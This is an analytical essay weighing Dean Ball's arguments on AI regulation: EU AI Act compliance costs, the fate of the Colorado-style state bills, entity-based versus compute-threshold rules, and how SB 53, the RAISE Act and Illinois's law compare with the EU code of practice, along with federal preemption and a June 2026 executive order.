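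These percentages can still understate the burden on a small developer, because some costs are fixed. Anyone who develops a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for building and checking products. Renda and colleagues put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. They estimated that a company with 50 employees and no such system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one product to market, which could easily exceed the cost of developing it. Part of the money is for outside audits, which the final Act does not require for most stand-alone systems, such as CV sorters.

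People already disagreed in 2021 about whether to count this expense. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's paper, said his figure included it. Commission staff called that "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The estimates also omit the cost of outside legal advice and the sales a company loses by launching late, both of which would raise the total.

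Ball was right that the study predates ChatGPT. If office workers use chatbots for hiring and lending decisions, more than a tenth of AI use could count as high-risk. It is also unclear how well a European estimate fits the American bills. Almost all of them made developers liable for negligence, when the EU had just dropped its own plan for AI liability, and they did not copy the EU's product certification. The CEPS figures do not cover the many lawsuits Ball expected.

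More recent evidence comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on a workshop and 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies preparing for it complained about duplicate paperwork and unclear definitions, and some were avoiding high-risk products altogether. The German bank N26 said the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with banking rules it already followed.

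That overlap partly supports CEPS's lower figure, since the bank already does most of the work, but it also supports Ball's complaint about paperwork, since the bank expects to document the same work twice. Small firms reported the most difficulty, although the recruitment software company Empion said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that it had always documented its systems. The interviews can't show what an average company will pay. The German AI Association, an industry group that supported the study, has elsewhere put the annual cost at €300,000, as cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is close to CEPS's first-year estimate for a small developer, but the association's members would have to pay these costs.

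### Is the harm large enough?

Ball did not think algorithmic discrimination was a big enough problem to justify these costs. He cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition errors. Charges were dropped in all eight cases. He knew of no study comparing that record with arrests made without AI, but thought it likely that the software made fewer mistakes than people.

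Ball took another case more seriously, in which hospitals had used software that recommended less care for Black patients. The software had learned this from records showing that less money was spent on them. He called the system poorly designed, but asked whether it merited "the imposition of the AI Act on the American economy". He argued that civil rights and consumer protection laws already prohibit discrimination, and that regulators can enforce them when a problem comes to light.

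One reply is that existing law acts only after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software filtered the applications, let alone how it treated the other applicants. The European Commission argued similarly in 2021 that AI makes it hard for authorities "to verify compliance with and enforce the existing rules". Records written in advance would at least give an investigator some evidence to start from.

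The eight arrests are weak evidence for Ball's side. They are only the cases a newspaper could find, and they come from policing, while the state bills mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending. The hospital software is a better test, and it favours the bills' supporters, since one design error affected many patients and none of them could see it. Still, an impact assessment would have caught the error only if someone had compared patients by how ill they were rather than by how much hospitals had spent on them. Neither Ball's essay nor the Commission's summary offers evidence on how often assessments catch such errors.

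### What became of the bills

Ball ended the essay by predicting that, without a "major course correction", AI would be "the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history" within a year or two. By August 2025 he was reporting in Hyperdimensional that the template had reached nearly 20 states and then "collapsed nearly everywhere".

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. That month Capriglione replaced his Texas bill with a version that "massively curtails" the original, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. Texas passed the smaller bill in June. It prohibits AI built with the intent to discriminate, but does not require private companies to write impact assessments. Connecticut's Senate approved SB 2 in 2025, but the bill died in the House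 without a vote.

Part of the reason was that the bills had critics on both sides. Free-market groups, including the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, where Ball then worked, thought they would slow innovation. Consumer groups objected that companies could escape the requirements by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's output. States kept regulating AI, but Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, that states had moved from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws based on transparency.

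Colorado held out longest. Its governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 205 in 2024 while complaining of its "complex compliance regime", and in August 2025 lawmakers postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 15 May 2026, so the original law never took effect.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the risk assessments, according to the law firm FKKS. It focuses on transparency and limits consumers' rights to cases where a decision goes against them. When an AI system discriminates, developers and the businesses that use it share liability under existing anti-discrimination law, which Ball had wanted states to rely on.

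## How does Ball compare the European code with American state and federal policy?

While the Colorado-style bills were failing, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which dealt only with catastrophic harm from the most capable models, were close to becoming law. In August 2025 Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that they could give America an alternative to the European code as a transparency standard. He thought the United States could, over time, use its industrial and diplomatic power to persuade other governments, including the EU's, to adopt the lighter approach.

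### Why Ball preferred the state bills

Both bills required large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defined as single incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would write their own frameworks without official approval, but the state could act if they broke their own rules. Ball called this "public regulation of private regulation". He liked it because companies could experiment with different safety methods and the thresholds exempted startups.

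Ball also worried that once a state can enforce a company's framework, later legislatures can keep adding to what it must contain. He thought the draft bills were already heading that way, since they called for developers to state whether they could promptly shut down copies of their models, whom they would notify and how quickly. He worried that the audits planned in SB 53 would turn into box-checking, as he thinks audits tend to do except in fields with hard facts, such as accounting. The bills were also written as if frontier developers made purely digital systems. If the leading developers of 2030 build robots, rules written for chatbots could end up governing machines in schools and factories "almost by mistake".

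Ball was not sure whom the bills would help, and noted that the harms they covered were not the ones the public was experiencing. But he found the risks "believable enough" for governments to prepare for.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The AI Act's extra duties depend mainly on whether a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. Ball has argued against such thresholds since 2024, when Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* listed the European figure among its examples. His main argument was that developers try to use less computing power whether or not a law exists, because it costs money. He pointed to Cohere, whose new model beat the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. He contrasted developers with banks, which generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape the American banking rules that depend,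 in some cases, on how much capital a bank holds.

Ball says lawmakers then have two options. They can keep raising the threshold, so that it covers only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below it. Or they can leave it unchanged and regulate more and more of the industry as computing gets cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a further argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, citing o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The model performs better when it has more computing power to think before it answers, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that power. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

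Training compute had also become harder to count. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computing power counts. Counting is harder still for a model that keeps learning after release. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one and exempt in the other. Lawmakers could instead name dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

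Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the rules apply. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Both the figure and the light requirements are only illustrations. The same spending threshold could be used to require simple disclosure or inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

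Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan describe do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government then steals, or overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly autonomous model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

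Their approach would also avoid disputes over when an updated model counts as new. A company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or deploying, with extra reports for major decisions in between.

A company might try to stay under the spending limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tests for this, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. But they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models from companies below the limit. In 2024 Ball raised the same problem with compute thresholds that rise with the frontier, and it applies equally to a $1 billion spending limit.

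Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* still defends compute thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. They do exempt most developers, and a company can estimate before training whether it will exceed them.

In practice, the European and American rules are more alike than these categories suggest. The Act selects companies by their models, but the code also covers insider threats, staff incentives and internal channels for raising concerns, which involve the whole company. SB 53 also starts from the model, covering developers that have trained one with at least 10^26 operations, but it reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

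The difference is clearer for models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. California makes large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

### Is the code much heavier?

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both changed after Ball described them as bills. California dropped the yearly audits planned for after 2030, and incident reports now go to its Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on condition that it be amended. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought it into line with California's law.

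Most of the details in the table come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. New York's revenue limit and fine come from "New York RAISE Act", a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

| | European code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
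| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| What is published | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | The safety framework | The safety framework, in more detail than in California |
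| What goes only to the regulator | Full frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports (in the bill, to the Attorney General) | Incident reports; otherwise similar to California |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Required for new frontier models, unless similarly safe to an earlier one | Not required (the bill had audits after 2030) | Not required |
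| Highest penalty | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Ball was right that the code is heavier overall, especially on outside evaluation, reports to the regulator and fines. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. After an incident, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve it, then a final report within 60 days.

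The state laws are stricter in other ways. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than any of the code's deadlines except the two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory that has ten days to report a death to Brussels could therefore have only three to report it to New York, if the death meets the state's definition of an incident. Both states also make companies publish their frameworks, while the code calls only for summaries. Brundage and Ball had asked the EU for published frameworks in 2024.

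California gives whistleblowers firmer protection as well. Its law forbids retaliation against staff who work on risk and report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on their response to each report.

The biggest developers can't choose the lighter rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have to follow California's law and have also signed the code's safety chapter. The state laws would reduce their obligations only if the EU accepted an American standard in place of the code. The EU has shown little sign of doing so thus far, and it did not defer the Act's duties for general-purpose models when it amended the Act in July 2026.

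### Are the state laws too weak?

A company that publishes a poor safety framework and follows it complies with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The advocacy group adds that in the past two years, all three leading developers have retreated from or found ways around their own safety promises.

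An August 2026 opinion piece in Fortune compared AI safety oversight with accounting, where companies do not decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit. It supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The European code provides only part of this independence, because signatories need outside evaluators but still decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

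Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as the third state law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The law follows the other two but adds independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI". These audits can reveal when a developer has broken its promises, but a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

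In June 2026 Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency language in the three laws was "remarkably similar". He saw this as states converging on a common framework rather than creating a patchwork. He also counted the Illinois audits as a success for private oversight, an idea he had worked on since late 2024. He had been warier in August 2025, when he worried that auditors would just check boxes and that legislatures would tighten the rules. Engine, which speaks for startups, is less pleased with the convergence and warns that rules designed for the largest developers also affect the small companies that build on their models.

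### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Ball is much more critical of other state AI laws. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (January 2026), he wrote that there were too many substantive bills for him to cover them all and that a true patchwork of state laws was likely.

Many of the state bills contained heavy requirements labeled "transparency." One New York bill would make every generative AI developer, including open-source developers, post the web address of every training data source. Another would make health insurers submit the algorithms and training data of any AI they use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An insurer that used GPT-5.2 would have to hand over OpenAI's training data, which it is unlikely to have. A Washington State bill would adopt the EU's ban on inferring emotions in classrooms and extend it to mental health conditions.

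Ball concluded that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, "really must be expansive", though it should stop short of a complete ban on state AI regulation. He had proposed his own federal law the previous October in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. In January he described its preemption as narrower than many other supporters of preemption wanted, but said it would have displaced almost every bill he had just discussed.

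The Senate had already rejected a much blunter version, a proposed ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, when it removed the measure from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The Center for American Progress (2025) reports that the vote was 99 to 1 and blames the defeat on serious drafting flaws and procedural problems.

Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that a second attempt in Congress also failed. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order promising a federal framework, and the White House published one in March 2026. Ball hoped the order would succeed, but warned that the president's power to act without Congress was limited.

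The most developed proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would set federal rules for frontier AI. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would also bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Ball called the draft imperfect but "a giant leap" for Congress. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

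The draft's wording does not match Ball's priorities well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate model development, so the draft would probably displace them, while bills on pricing or AI therapy might survive. Ball complained in the June interview that supporters of preemption concentrate on the frontier safety laws, which he considers the best drafted, and overlook the areas where states really are creating a patchwork.

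No federal law had settled the matter by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC had contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Ball said in the interview that the order created a voluntary programme for testing frontier models 30 days before release. Most of the details are classified, and intelligence agencies run the tests.

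Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government restricted it three days later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

On 26 June Ball responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, writing that the order had established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had some kind of safety standard. But he thought the government's security concerns were legitimate, and blamed people who had spent the previous year playing down the risks.

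Ball's complaint about secrecy is stronger than his claim that the order created a licensing system. The government acted against Fable 5 through export controls, a separate power from the voluntary testing programme. Ball said in the interview that officials had probably used the first tool that would get the model off the market, and that he did not think they were announcing a general policy. The restrictions on Fable 5 also ended on 30 June, four days after his essay, once there was a fix for the security flaw behind them. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, uses a more cautious term for the situation, "ad hoc governance".

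Ball wants Congress to start from the state laws and make them federal. Private auditors certified by the government would then check whether companies follow their safety frameworks and how they govern the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which happens before any public release. Different auditors could specialise in cyberattacks, biology or this AI research inside companies. Companies could be required to get certified, or the government could reward certification with protection in lawsuits or by buying only from certified companies.

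He prefers private auditors to a government agency partly because they can pay technical experts more and buy computing power faster. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an American agency, which he hopes would ease the "already large and steadily growing regulatory burden" on American companies in places like the EU. This hope is more modest than the one he had in August 2025, because Europe would only have to accept American audits, not adopt American rules. The code already requires outside evaluators, so one audit might serve both systems if the AI Office agreed.

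Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of this kind. He accepted the criticism that the auditors would at first hold companies only to their own standards. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write excellent standards, and that the leading developers are best placed to try.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also warns that in most such proposals the verifiers compete for developers' business, so a verifier that refuses to certify a company may lose it as a customer. Third Way wants to require a government body or independent verifiers to vet models before release, and would keep models off the market if they fail.

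The June restrictions weaken the claim that America offers the lighter alternative, though Ball did not compare them with the European rules. A developer can read the code and see its deadlines, and does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Commission can restrict or recall the model later, but under a published law. In June 2026 American developers did not know what would satisfy Washington. Ball wrote in the same essay that the crypto industry had learned to prefer "clear and predictable regulation" to the raw exercise of state power. By that test, the European code was better than federal policy that month, though SB 53 is also public and is much lighter than the code.

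The restrictions may also make it harder to persuade other governments to follow America. Ball said in the interview that people abroad, especially in Europe, had often told him they feared the United States would turn off the models in anger. He had tried to reassure them, both while in government and afterwards. The US government then cut off all non-Americans from Fable 5 with about 90 minutes' notice.
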